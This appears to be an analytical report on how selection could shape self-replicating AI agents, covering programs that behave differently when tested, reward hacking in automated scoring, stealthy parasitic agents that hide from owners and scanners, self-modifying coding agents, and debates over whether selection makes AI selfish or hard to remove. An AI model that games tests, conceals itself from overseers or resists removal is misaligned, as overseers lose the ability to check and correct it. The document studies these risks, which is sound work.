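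The result changes if deception uses up effort that could have gone into capability. Selection then maximises the sum of capability and the gain from deception, which can reduce either one. Suppose an honest program reaches a capability of 1.5, while one that gains 0.5 from deception reaches only 1.2. The deceptive program wins with a total of 1.7, but the population ends up less capable than it could have been. If the same deception lowered capability to 0.9, the total would be 1.4 and the honest program would win.

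The abilities to help and to deceive people might also increase together. An agent that understands people well enough to help them may find it easier to mislead them. Selection for capability would then also increase the ability to deceive, though whether an agent used that ability would depend on what it gained from deception.

Harris's formula leaves out punishment, since deception can only add to fitness in it. Suppose instead that deception adds 0.5 to fitness when undetected and subtracts 1.5 when detected. Deception then raises fitness on average if evaluators catch it less than a quarter of the time. Catching it more often would favour honest programs, but it would also favour any deceptive variant that is harder to catch, as with the concealed agents.

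### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgment. He argues that this would remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators, because a program gains nothing by impressing people whose opinions don't affect which programs get copied. He acknowledges that programs might still score well without doing what the designers intended, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

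That narrower claim is sound, but Ofria's experiment limits its value. His test was automatic and measured an objective quantity, the speed of copying, but it selected for programs that behaved misleadingly when tested. Nothing in the experiment rewarded persuading a person, yet the result misled Ofria until he investigated.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues also includes simpler failures of automated scoring. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, copies the candidate programs that pass the most tests. When researchers asked it to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as correctly sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave it and all the others perfect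 marks. When the researchers limited processor use, some programs went to sleep forever, because sleeping did not count as use.

The researchers discovered some of these failures by looking at the programs. In an experiment on evolving virtual creatures that could jump, scores improved almost tenfold. The researchers learned only by watching the creatures that they were tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Objective criteria therefore exclude one kind of deception but remove a check that catches others.

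Inspecting programs without scoring them is still part of selection if it leads to deletions. If inspectors delete every program that looks suspicious, programs that look innocent leave more copies. Inspection exerts no such pressure only if its results never affect which programs get copied. Researchers could use this kind of inspection to discover that a score was failing, but changing the score in response would bring some of the pressure back.

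Whether programs can detect that they are being scored may matter more than whether a person or a machine scores them. Ofria succeeded when he stopped relying on a separate test and measured actual behaviour. In Avida, a program that copied itself too fast did no harm before it was deleted. Measuring actual behaviour is harder with AI agents that could do damage, because they could do it while they are being measured in normal use.

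Harris's remedy also requires someone to control which programs get copied. If agents spread by their own success, nobody sets the criteria for copying. Their spread then depends partly on the judgments of the people they deal with, so selection can favour agents that exploit people they can fool.

### Hosts that reward useful agents

The extraction model includes only the host's losses, but many owners install agents to do useful work. Suppose an agent does work worth v a day for its host, and the owner reacts only to the net loss, e − v. The agent's removal rate then stays at δ as long as e is no greater than v.

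With v = 0.1 and the original numbers, R0 is highest when extraction is exactly 0.1, so the host loses nothing. The agent's removal rate is then 0.05 and its R0 is 6.3, compared with 4.9 for the concealed parasite. Adding the same concealment to the useful agent would lower its best R0 to about 6.0, because it has little left to hide and the penalty for hiding would still apply. Selection therefore favours the open agent in this example, without any special preference for honesty.

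The advantage is weaker in an expanding population. While hosts are plentiful, growth is still fastest at an extraction of 1.0, ten times what the agent gives back. The example also assumes that useful work doesn't slow the agent's copying. If it slowed copying by more than about a fifth, the concealed parasite would have the higher R0.

*Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports that a virus became less harmful when it spread from parent plants to their offspring. A virus that spreads only in this way needs its host to reproduce, so harming the host reduces its own chances of spreading. Similarly, an agent that could spread only when the company using it grew and installed it on more machines would limit its own spread by harming that company. If the agent could also copy itself to strangers' machines, selection against harming the company would weaken.

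Owners can respond only to the value they perceive. An agent that only convinces its owner that it does work worth 0.1 a day would have the same R0 of 6.3 as one that does the work, and would take its 0.1 without giving anything in return. This is Harris's problem, with the host as the evaluator. The personas that GPT-4o users spread in 2025 show that people will copy a prompt because they value what it produces, whether or not it benefits them. Rewards for useful agents discourage deception only to the extent that owners can check the work.

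### Does stealth in malware come from selection?

Much existing malicious software hides, but this does not prove that selection produces stealth, because people wrote most of the disguises, including those of the polymorphic viruses. A programmer who knows how a scanner works can design a way around it without testing thousands of random variants.

Selection still acts after the design stage. Scanners remove the versions they recognise, so the survivors are harder to recognise on average, and programmers are likely to build on those. This is close to the breeder scenario, in which people decide which variants to copy, except that the defenders also unintentionally influence the outcome.

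Language models are trained on text that includes material about security software, so an AI agent built on one could write a disguise for its successor even if none of its ancestors had been caught. The disguise would then come from directed variation, and selection would affect only how far it spread. The person who launched the agent might also have told it to hide.

Finding a hidden agent therefore does not show that selection made it hide. As with the personas, researchers would have to trace descent and show that some agents left more copies because they inherited a better ability to hide. The Avida experiment comes closest to showing this, because nobody designed the programs' response to the test and the faster programs remained in the population only if they passed.

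## Does digital evolution outpace biological evolution?

How soon selection could give agents a trait such as stealth depends on how fast they evolve. One population can evolve faster than another by going through more generations a day, producing more useful variants in each generation, gaining more from each variant, or improving for longer. Although computers copy files in seconds, agents could be ahead of bacteria on some of these measures and far behind on others.

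### Generations per day

In the late 1980s Richard Lenski, who led the 2003 Avida study, started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that his laboratory has kept going for decades. Every day the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold. Each doubling is one generation, so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day. Microbes can go through up to tens of generations a day, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*.

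How long a generation takes in Avida depends on the computer. Suppose a program needs 300 instructions to copy itself and the computer executes a million simulated instructions a second. In a population of 3,600, each program would then copy itself about once a second. At that speed, the 16,000 generations of the 2003 experiment would take about five hours, whereas Lenski's bacteria would need more than six years.

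AI agents are much slower than Avida programs, because they have to install a large model or earn the money for another server.

| Population | Time per generation | Generations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Avida programs (assumed computer speed) | about 1 second | about 80,000 |
| Palisade's four-machine chain of AI agents | 54 minutes | 27 |
| *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks | 3.6 hours | 6.6 |
| Agents in the first budget example | 5 days | 0.2 |

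Palisade's time of 54 minutes is probably close to a best case, because agents that had to find their own targets or cover their own costs would take longer.

### What 60,000 generations did for bacteria

Lenski's team measures fitness by growing an evolved population together with a reference strain and dividing one growth rate by the other. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two formulas for how fitness w rises with the number of generations t. One has a ceiling at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness. The other is a power law, which has no ceiling:

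w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The power law gives a fitness of 1.46 after 10,000 generations, 1.70 after 50,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. The first 10,000 generations raise fitness by 46%, and the last 10,000 by 1.7%. The gains shrink partly because beneficial mutations tend to help less in bacteria that are already well adapted.

The team ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations to see which formula better predicted fitness in later generations. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the formula with a ceiling. After about 25 years' worth of daily transfers, improvement had slowed greatly but showed no sign of stopping.

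*The stagnation paradox* points out that although the evolved bacteria are fitter in competition, they produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each is grown separately. The experiment may also understate how much fitness bacteria can gain. According to *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, the flasks are a gentle environment and the ancestor was probably already well adapted to the laboratory. Some shorter experiments under harsher conditions produced larger gains.

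New abilities were much rarer than small improvements. The broth always contained citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food. One population evolved the ability to use it after 31,000 generations (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012, *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*). None of the other 11 had done so after 30 years (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

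### Antibiotics and influenza

Bacteria can change much faster when a single obstacle stands between them and food. In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues described a plate that uses this effect. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes the plate as 120 by 60 centimetres, with regions of increasing antibiotic concentration. The bacteria start in a region without the drug, and when they have used up the food there, only resistant mutants can spread into the next region. Baym's team used the antibiotic trimethoprim. *Spatial structure* calls the experiment pivotal because it showed resistant strains emerging and spreading across space.

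A later experiment on a plate of this type used ampicillin. The lowest dose was twice what the ancestor could withstand, and each dose after that was five times the previous one. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports that the bacteria reached the highest dose within nine days and that their resistance had risen more than 400-fold.

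*E. coli* achieved a 400-fold gain in nine days in one environment and a 72% gain in 25 years in another. The two figures measure different things, but the difference is large enough to matter. Populations improve quickly when the environment favors a trait they have never been selected for. Self-replicating agents would start in that position, since their designers did not build them to spread, and their first gains might be large for that reason alone.

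RNA viruses evolve through large populations and frequent copying errors. They make one error per 10,000 to 1,000,000 letters copied, about a hundred times the rate of DNA viruses, according to *Determinants of Virus Variation, Evolution, and Host Adaptation*. *Triple Combination Antiviral Drug (TCAD) Composed of Amantadine, Oseltamivir, and Ribavirin* applies a rate near the low end, two errors per million letters, to influenza, whose genome has about 14,000 letters. It assumes that one infected person produces 5 × 10¹¹ virus particles. With those figures, a single infection produces every possible one-letter change about 300,000 times. A specific pair of changes appears only about once in every four or five infections, and a specific set of three almost never appears. Random mutation in a huge population therefore readily finds improvements that need one change but rarely finds those that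 need several at once.

### How many successful variants a day?

Population size, mutation and generation time can be combined in one estimate. Suppose a population has N copies, each new copy has a chance U of carrying a beneficial change, and that change raises its number of offspring by a fraction s. Then NU such variants appear in each generation. Most die out by chance while they are still rare, and J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that about 2s of them survive if s is small. The supply of successful variants per generation is therefore about

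2NUs

A bacterial population of 10 million (N), with a beneficial mutation rate of one in a million (U) and a selective advantage of 0.05 (s), would produce one successful variant per generation, or 6.6 a day. A population of 1,000 agents with U = 0.05, the same s and a generation time of five days would produce five per generation, or one a day. The agent figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured U or s for self-replicating agents.

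| | N | U | Time per generation | Successful variants per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3.6 hours | 6.6 |
| Agents | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 days | 1 |
| More agents | 10,000 | 0.05 | 5 days | 10 |
| Faster copying | 1,000 | 0.05 | 54 minutes | 133 |
| Fewer useful changes | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 days | 0.1 |

In the first comparison, the agents' rate of evolution is within a factor of seven of the bacteria's only because each agent copy is 50,000 times as likely to carry a useful change. The agents would overtake the bacteria with more than 6,600 copies, or with a generation time below about 18 hours. Either seems possible for an established population but is unlikely for a new one.

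A larger advantage per variant would speed up the agents' evolution in two ways. If s were 0.2, about 31% of the useful variants would survive (2s is an overestimate at that size), raising the supply to about three a day. Each variant's advantage would also be four times as large.

The mutation rate, U, can also evolve. Three of the nine Lenski populations tested had acquired unusually high mutation rates, and earlier measurements had shown that such populations gained fitness faster.

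But a successful variant in this sense has only escaped early extinction and still has to spread. With a 5% advantage, it needs about 330 generations to grow from one copy to half of a population of ten million. The bacteria take 50 days to do this, and hundreds of other successful variants appear in that time. Bacteria that reproduce only by dividing can't combine these variants, so the lineages that carry them compete and most lose. Biologists call this clonal interference, and Lenski and colleagues count it among the main influences on how fast their populations improve.

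Among 1,000 agents, the same variant needs only about 140 generations to reach half the population. That takes almost two years at five days per generation, but about five days at 54 minutes per generation. Generation time therefore affects both how often useful variants appear and how quickly each one spreads. Agents that have to earn the money for every copy would evolve slowly this way, even if their variants were excellent.

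### Design, memory and borrowed code

The estimate models agents as bacteria with a high rate of useful mutation. Its formula leaves out some other ways agents can change.

Directed variation raises the beneficial mutation rate (U) and the selective advantage of each mutation (s), and can also make several changes together. A new copying routine might require edits to five files, each of which would be useless or harmful alone. No influenza infection produces enough virus particles for five specific mutations to be likely to appear together in one of them, but a language model can write all five edits in one attempt.

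A population can improve faster still if parents pass on what they have learned, as Zhou and Freeman's agents did with their notes. If every agent discovers a 5% improvement and writes it down for its copies, the whole population is 5% better in the next generation, whereas a single variant with the same advantage would need 140 generations to reach half the population. But a wrong note would spread just as fast, and if all the agents learned it from the same source, they would all make the same mistake.

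Borrowing code reduces the number of improvements lost to clonal interference, because one agent can combine improvements from several lineages. Bacteria do something similar by exchanging genes. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* notes that gene exchange plays a major role in spreading resistance outside the laboratory, although its plate experiments deliberately excluded it. Laboratory rates may therefore understate how fast bacteria adapt in hospitals. But agents could borrow more widely than bacteria, since they can also use code that people have published for unrelated purposes.

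### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some of the most direct measurements of directed variation come from coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. Researchers keep these agents in isolated environments, so they do not spread to other machines. Researchers score them on programming tasks and use a preset rule to choose which ones become parents, so the agents evolve under a fitness function.

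In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so they tested each new version instead. Their system started with one simple agent. Over 80 iterations, it repeatedly picked a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied its own results, proposed a new feature and built it into a modified copy of itself.

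The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improved agents could, for example, replace particular lines in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, or make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

Without the archive, when the system always continued from the newest working version, it reached only 23% on SWE-bench. The system reached 39% when the original agent made all the modifications, so that better agents could not design their successors. The line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent might have discarded them, as it would have discarded the slow starter in the tree model.

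Even with directed changes, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, the minimum an agent needs to produce a successor. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. Testing would account for around $14,000 of that total, since evaluating one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 and about 41 agents worked.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvements are general because they carry over to other models, but the evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. However, the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot, using OpenAI's o3-mini, added little more than one percentage point when the team tried it with two Claude models.

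Several successors followed, including two described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Live-SWE-agent alters its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by how well its descendants do, which is an attempt to estimate something close to a program's lineage exponent instead of relying on the program's own score.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept that method and gave the agents better evidence. An agent can compare its own behaviour on two tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled a task that it failed itself. In the second case, it works out what the other agent did better and adapts that to its own code, without copying the other agent's files. Both systems used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and produced 24 new variants per run.

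| | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine took 96 hours for its SWE-bench run and 40 hours for Polyglot on eight high-end GPUs. Its Polyglot scaffold raised the score on a harder set of repair tasks from 16.7% to 26.7%, whereas the Huxley-Gödel scaffold lowered it from 16.7% to 13.3%.

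Without the comparisons between lineages, the Polyglot score was 74.6% instead of 93.2%, which suggests that borrowing helps. But the older system, which has neither of the new methods, scored 77.9%, so chance alone can apparently shift these scores by several points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited the number of runs, and that the models' training data may have included some of the public test material.

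These runs suggest that a U of 0.05 is reasonable for changes a language model makes to raise a measured score. At that rate, about one of 24 variants would include a useful change, and a rise of 42 percentage points probably took more than one. However, an agent that solves more programming tasks doesn't necessarily leave more copies. A self-replicating agent also gets no test results showing which of its behaviors led to its removal.

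### Evolving Core War programs with a language model

Language models can supply the variation for other kinds of programs too. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, models propose changes to code and the system keeps those that score well. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with discoveries in scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication. These problems are fixed, but a population of agents would face rivals and defenders that change in response.

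Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the programs. Without evolution, its programs beat an average of 1.7% of 294 programs written by people. The team then ran 1,000 steps of alteration and selection against each human program separately. For 89.1% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win.

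That figure is for the whole set of evolved programs, which contains a specialist for each opponent. On average, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human-written programs.

In the main experiment, each new program had to do well against all the earlier winners at once. The experiment is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with their competitors. Over successive rounds, the winners became better at fighting human-written programs they had not faced before, and one of the best beat or tied 84.5% of them.

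When each program had to beat only the latest winner, the results often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Adding up to ten earlier winners as opponents reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. Programs can therefore keep changing without improving overall, and agents that adapted only to the latest security measure might become vulnerable again to an older one.

The experiment doesn't show how much the language model contributed, since Kumar and colleagues report no comparison with random mutation. They expect a model's knowledge to speed up the search greatly in a programming language where most random programs do nothing. Larger models did not clearly do better in preliminary tests, which suggests that beyond some point the quality of the proposals did not limit evolution.

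### Does digital evolution level off?

Researchers in artificial life have long wanted to build a system that keeps producing new things without limit, as life on Earth appears to. They call this property open-endedness. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces current work on self-modifying agents back to this goal. Earlier digital systems tended to produce many novelties at first and then fewer and fewer.

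Often the environment has no further improvements to reward. An Avida program that performs all nine logic functions can gain nothing more from logic, and a coding agent that solves 93% of a benchmark can improve its score by at most seven percentage points. The coding agents above also ran on a fixed model, which presumably limits how much better instructions and tools can help, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system. Their agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents. Newer designs such as Hyperagents let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, but the set of tasks is still fixed.

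In *Digital Red Queen*, the programs' behaviour changed less in later rounds, even though their opponents kept changing. Part of this slowdown comes from the design, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opponents than the last. But programs from 96 independent runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained different. Kumar and colleagues compare this to different animals evolving eyes independently. The tendency was weak, and they estimate that full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

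A flattening curve doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. When Lenski's team fitted the formula with a ceiling to the early part of their bacterial data, it repeatedly underestimated later gains. Eighty iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine are far too few to distinguish slow growth from no growth, and Zhang and colleagues leave that question open.

Smaller improvements also cost more to detect. About 50 tasks are enough to distinguish an agent that solves 70% from one that solves 50%. Distinguishing 80% from 78% takes more than 3,000 tasks per agent, which would cost over $17,000 per agent at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per SWE-bench task. Developers can therefore afford to select for large improvements but often not for small ones.

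Natural selection needs no separate test of fitness, because a bacterium that is 1% fitter leaves more descendants whether or not anyone can measure the difference. The same would be true of self-replicating agents, but only in large populations. Chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than roughly 1/N, where N is the population size, so a population of 1,000 agents could not reliably accumulate advantages much below 0.1%. A population of ten million bacteria can accumulate advantages ten thousand times smaller.

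Bacteria can sustain large populations on far fewer resources than agents can. Each of Lenski's flasks supports millions of cells on a quarter of a milligram of glucose a day. At $8 per agent per day, as in the first budget example, 1,000 agents would cost $8,000 a day to run. Agents on hijacked machines would avoid that cost but would still need processors, and a model that runs slowly on weak hardware has longer generations. Agents can hardly match microbes in numbers, so their most plausible advantage is that each variant is better designed.

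### Evolution or better models?

AI agents have improved very quickly in recent years, mostly because developers trained better models rather than because agents evolved. After the Darwin Gödel Machine had run for two weeks in 2025, its best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks. The starting agent in the 2026 Mendel Gödel Machine experiment solved 68.3% before any evolution. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may not have used the same tasks or starting scaffold, but the newer model probably accounts for most of the difference.

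The agents could not have produced that model. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent able to rewrite code could in principle rewrite its own training program, but they left this for future work because training a model takes so much computing power. While training remains this demanding, a lineage of agents can refine its scaffold but depends on others to improve its weights.

New models could nevertheless speed up evolution among agents. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it installs a copy, which shortens the generation time, and it proposes better changes, which raises U. It would also change which agents are fittest, because a scaffold built to work around an old model's weaknesses may hinder a new one. Each time a company released a better model, a population could start a new period of rapid gains, like bacteria moved to a new environment.

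Progress from training shows up as unrelated agents improving together when they switch to a new model, whereas selection makes some lineages grow at the expense of others because of differences they inherited. Claude's improvement on Palisade's test between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came from Anthropic's training of the model. Selection played no part, since no agent in the test had inherited anything from an earlier one.

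## Does selection make AI systems selfish, or can it domesticate them?

Companies and their customers decide how many copies of a new model run, and those decisions are a form of selection even when the model comes from training rather than evolution. Some writers compare this selection to the struggle between wild animals and others compare it to dog breeding, so the two groups expect very different AI systems.

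### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known pessimistic account is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that, if both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary, because individuals, companies and armies want different things from them. They will resemble earlier agents, because developers copy, adjust or imitate what already works, and even a model trained from scratch reuses older designs and data. And people will adopt some agents more than others. He says web browsers already evolve this way. Chrome gained users while Internet Explorer lost them, and Microsoft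 then built its replacement browser on the same technology as Chrome.

Almost any successful product meets those conditions, so the first premise depends mainly on how strong competition is. Hendrycks expects companies to give agents vaguer goals and more authority, and to stop checking their work after months without an error, because checking costs money. He imagines one agent told never to break the law and another told not to get caught breaking it. The second has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more.

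His historical evidence is the move from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could read, to self-taught systems that their own developers don't fully understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, not that AI systems became more selfish. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that newer models score better on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want), partly because companies compete on alignment too. Those scores are reassuring only if the models behave the same way outside the tests.

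To support the second premise, Hendrycks describes lions that kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. He accepts that animals also cooperate, but doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people from AI. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people may have little to offer a far more capable agent. Animals also help their relatives, but AI agents would be more closely related to each other than to people. Groups whose members cooperate can beat other groups, but a group of AI agents would keep human members only if they were useful. He thinks worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives the process.

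### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often in ways that harm others. The agent needs no motive. For example, the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them both, and the fluke then lives in the animal's liver. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job often counts as selfish.

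With a definition this broad, the second premise is almost true by definition, because traits that help a variant spread become more common. But the broad definition also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds. Word processors, for example, spread at the expense of typists without ever resisting deletion. To predict agents that lie or hold on to power, one has to show that these behaviors lead to more copies in the environment where the agents compete. Hendrycks gives some reasons to expect this. Owners are less likely to remove an agent that is hard to switch off, and they may adopt one that only seems useful.

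Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, define a selfish motive more narrowly. An AI would have one if its own continued existence were among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. Unlike a parasitic fluke, such an agent could plan ahead and hide its intentions. It could also arise without selection, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep operating until it reaches that goal. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside and ask only whether selection would produce selfish AI.

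### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that it applies to AI, he uses the minimal definition, which includes selection by breeders. He then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce.

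Boudry and Friederich separate these cases using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population can score high or low on several dimensions, such as how accurately its members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria and beetles score high on most dimensions. Empires score lower because they grow and shrink but have no clear moment of reproduction. Boudry and Friederich add dimensions on which today's AI differs from most organisms.

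| | Most animals and plants | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, random changes | Changes that engineers choose, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Who decides what reproduces | Nobody | Developers, regulators and customers |

They consider the last row the most important. Even if the variants were random, whoever chose among them would determine the result. For centuries people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. That selection was as harsh as selection in the wild, but it favoured the opposite traits.

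Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models are fully domesticated, because developers, rather than competition in the wild, produced GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since people have bred dogs for fighting and an army could breed AI systems for killing.

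Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent model might work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be docile. They reply that a model would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers the objection if the model is scheming deliberately, but selection can also favour deceptive behaviour in programs without motives. The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves under test, for example, had no selfish intentions to hide. A breeder who can see only test results may likewise end up selecting for the ability to pass tests.

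### Can competition make a technology safer?

Companies also compete with each other, and competition can produce results that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer this concern with two examples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want to survive and regulators insist on safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety too.

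Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, as they can for a reactor. Developers also don't understand how their models work inside. But breeders, too, worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. They conclude that poor understanding makes accidents more likely without giving selfish variants an advantage.

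The airline comparison is strongest where the buyer suffers from the failure, as airline passengers do. A company that buys an aggressive sales agent may profit while strangers are harmed, and it has no reason to stop buying such agents unless the law makes it pay for the harm. Competition then favours whatever the buyer can see and values, which may include behaviour that harms everyone else.

### Breeders and ecosystems

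The biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. This closely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

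Most current examples belong to the breeder scenario. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (The Brighter Side of News) lists several from the paper, including systems that evolve better prompts and AutoML-Zero, which rediscovered basic machine learning ideas by evolving short programs from simple arithmetic. According to the paper, the ecosystem scenario is more likely to end in catastrophe, but breeding isn't safe either.

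One reason is that breeding for intelligence differs from breeding livestock. Giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape human control, so farmers could select for milk indefinitely without losing control of the herd. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. A figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a page from the authors' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also distinguishes traits that are linked to controllability from traits that are not.

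Boudry replies that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate can come only from programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence itself.

Chess programs are a poor test of the claim, because skill at chess is no use for anything else. The skills that make a general agent valuable, such as writing code and administering servers, are also the ones it would need to copy itself. Newer versions of Claude, for example, did far better on Palisade's replication test than older ones. Boudry may still be right that the desire to escape doesn't grow with the ability. But an agent with the ability, unlike a cow, could escape just because someone told it to.

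Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that testers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers, in *What Does AI Want?*, that all breeders worked this way until recently. But an AI model's failures can affect far more people than a bad dog, which bites only those near it. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million tasks. A test of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding no such failure, but if customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail badly about ten times a day.

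### Simple parasites and clever hosts

Müller and colleagues also argue that AI could be dangerous long before it is more intelligent than people. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The researchers ask "who was controlling whom" when farmers bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. They also suggest that language models already exploit another human weakness, the desire for affection and attention.

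Boudry considers this as redundant as saying that poodle genes manipulate us by being fluffy. People bred poodles because they liked them, and if a company breeds an AI to be addictive, the company's wish for profit explains the result. He compares addictive AI products to cigarettes.

The explanation works when someone intends the effect, but less well for the awakened personas that GPT-4o users passed on in 2025. Whether or not those prompts evolved, they spread because users became attached to the personas, and no breeder intended that result.

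Harm doesn't require manipulation either. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released large amounts of oxygen, made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. The oxygen was a waste product of a successful way of living, and the cyanobacteria gained nothing from the harm it did.

### Models that companies and users choose

The line between breeding and an ecosystem is hard to draw in practice. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't act on the distinction without something to measure. They want regulators to assess the whole system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities.

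Many people select commercial AI models, and they want different traits. A developer may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for skill at fraud. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, especially for open-weight models, which are easy to copy and change. Boudry says it is still breeding, but with many breeders, just as medieval farmers bred wheat without a central plan. He adds that varied tastes should lead to varied AI systems, as they did with dogs, so no single type should take over.

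Variety in owners' tastes doesn't help if the same trait benefits an agent whatever its owner wants. Hendrycks's hard-to-remove agent, for example, stays in use longer than an equally good rival that is easy to uninstall, whether its owner wants it for accounting, companionship or fraud. This happens even if no owner prefers an agent that resists removal.

The outcome depends on the combined effect of all the stages. Suppose the developer's checks remove 20% of manipulative variants, and users keep the remaining ones 30% more often than honest ones. Each full cycle then multiplies the ratio of manipulative to honest variants by 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Manipulative variants would need about 117 cycles to grow from 1% of agents to half. With four model releases a year, that would take 29 years, which gives developers plenty of time to notice. With new prompts and scaffolds every week, it would take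 a little over two years. If the checks removed 25%, the factor would be 0.975 and the manipulative variants would decline.

So this kind of selection can favour harmful traits, but it acts slowly on model weights, and a modest improvement in checking can reverse it. It is likely to produce agents that flatter their users or make themselves hard to replace, but it gives little reason to expect agents that want to dominate anyone.

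### Agents without an owner

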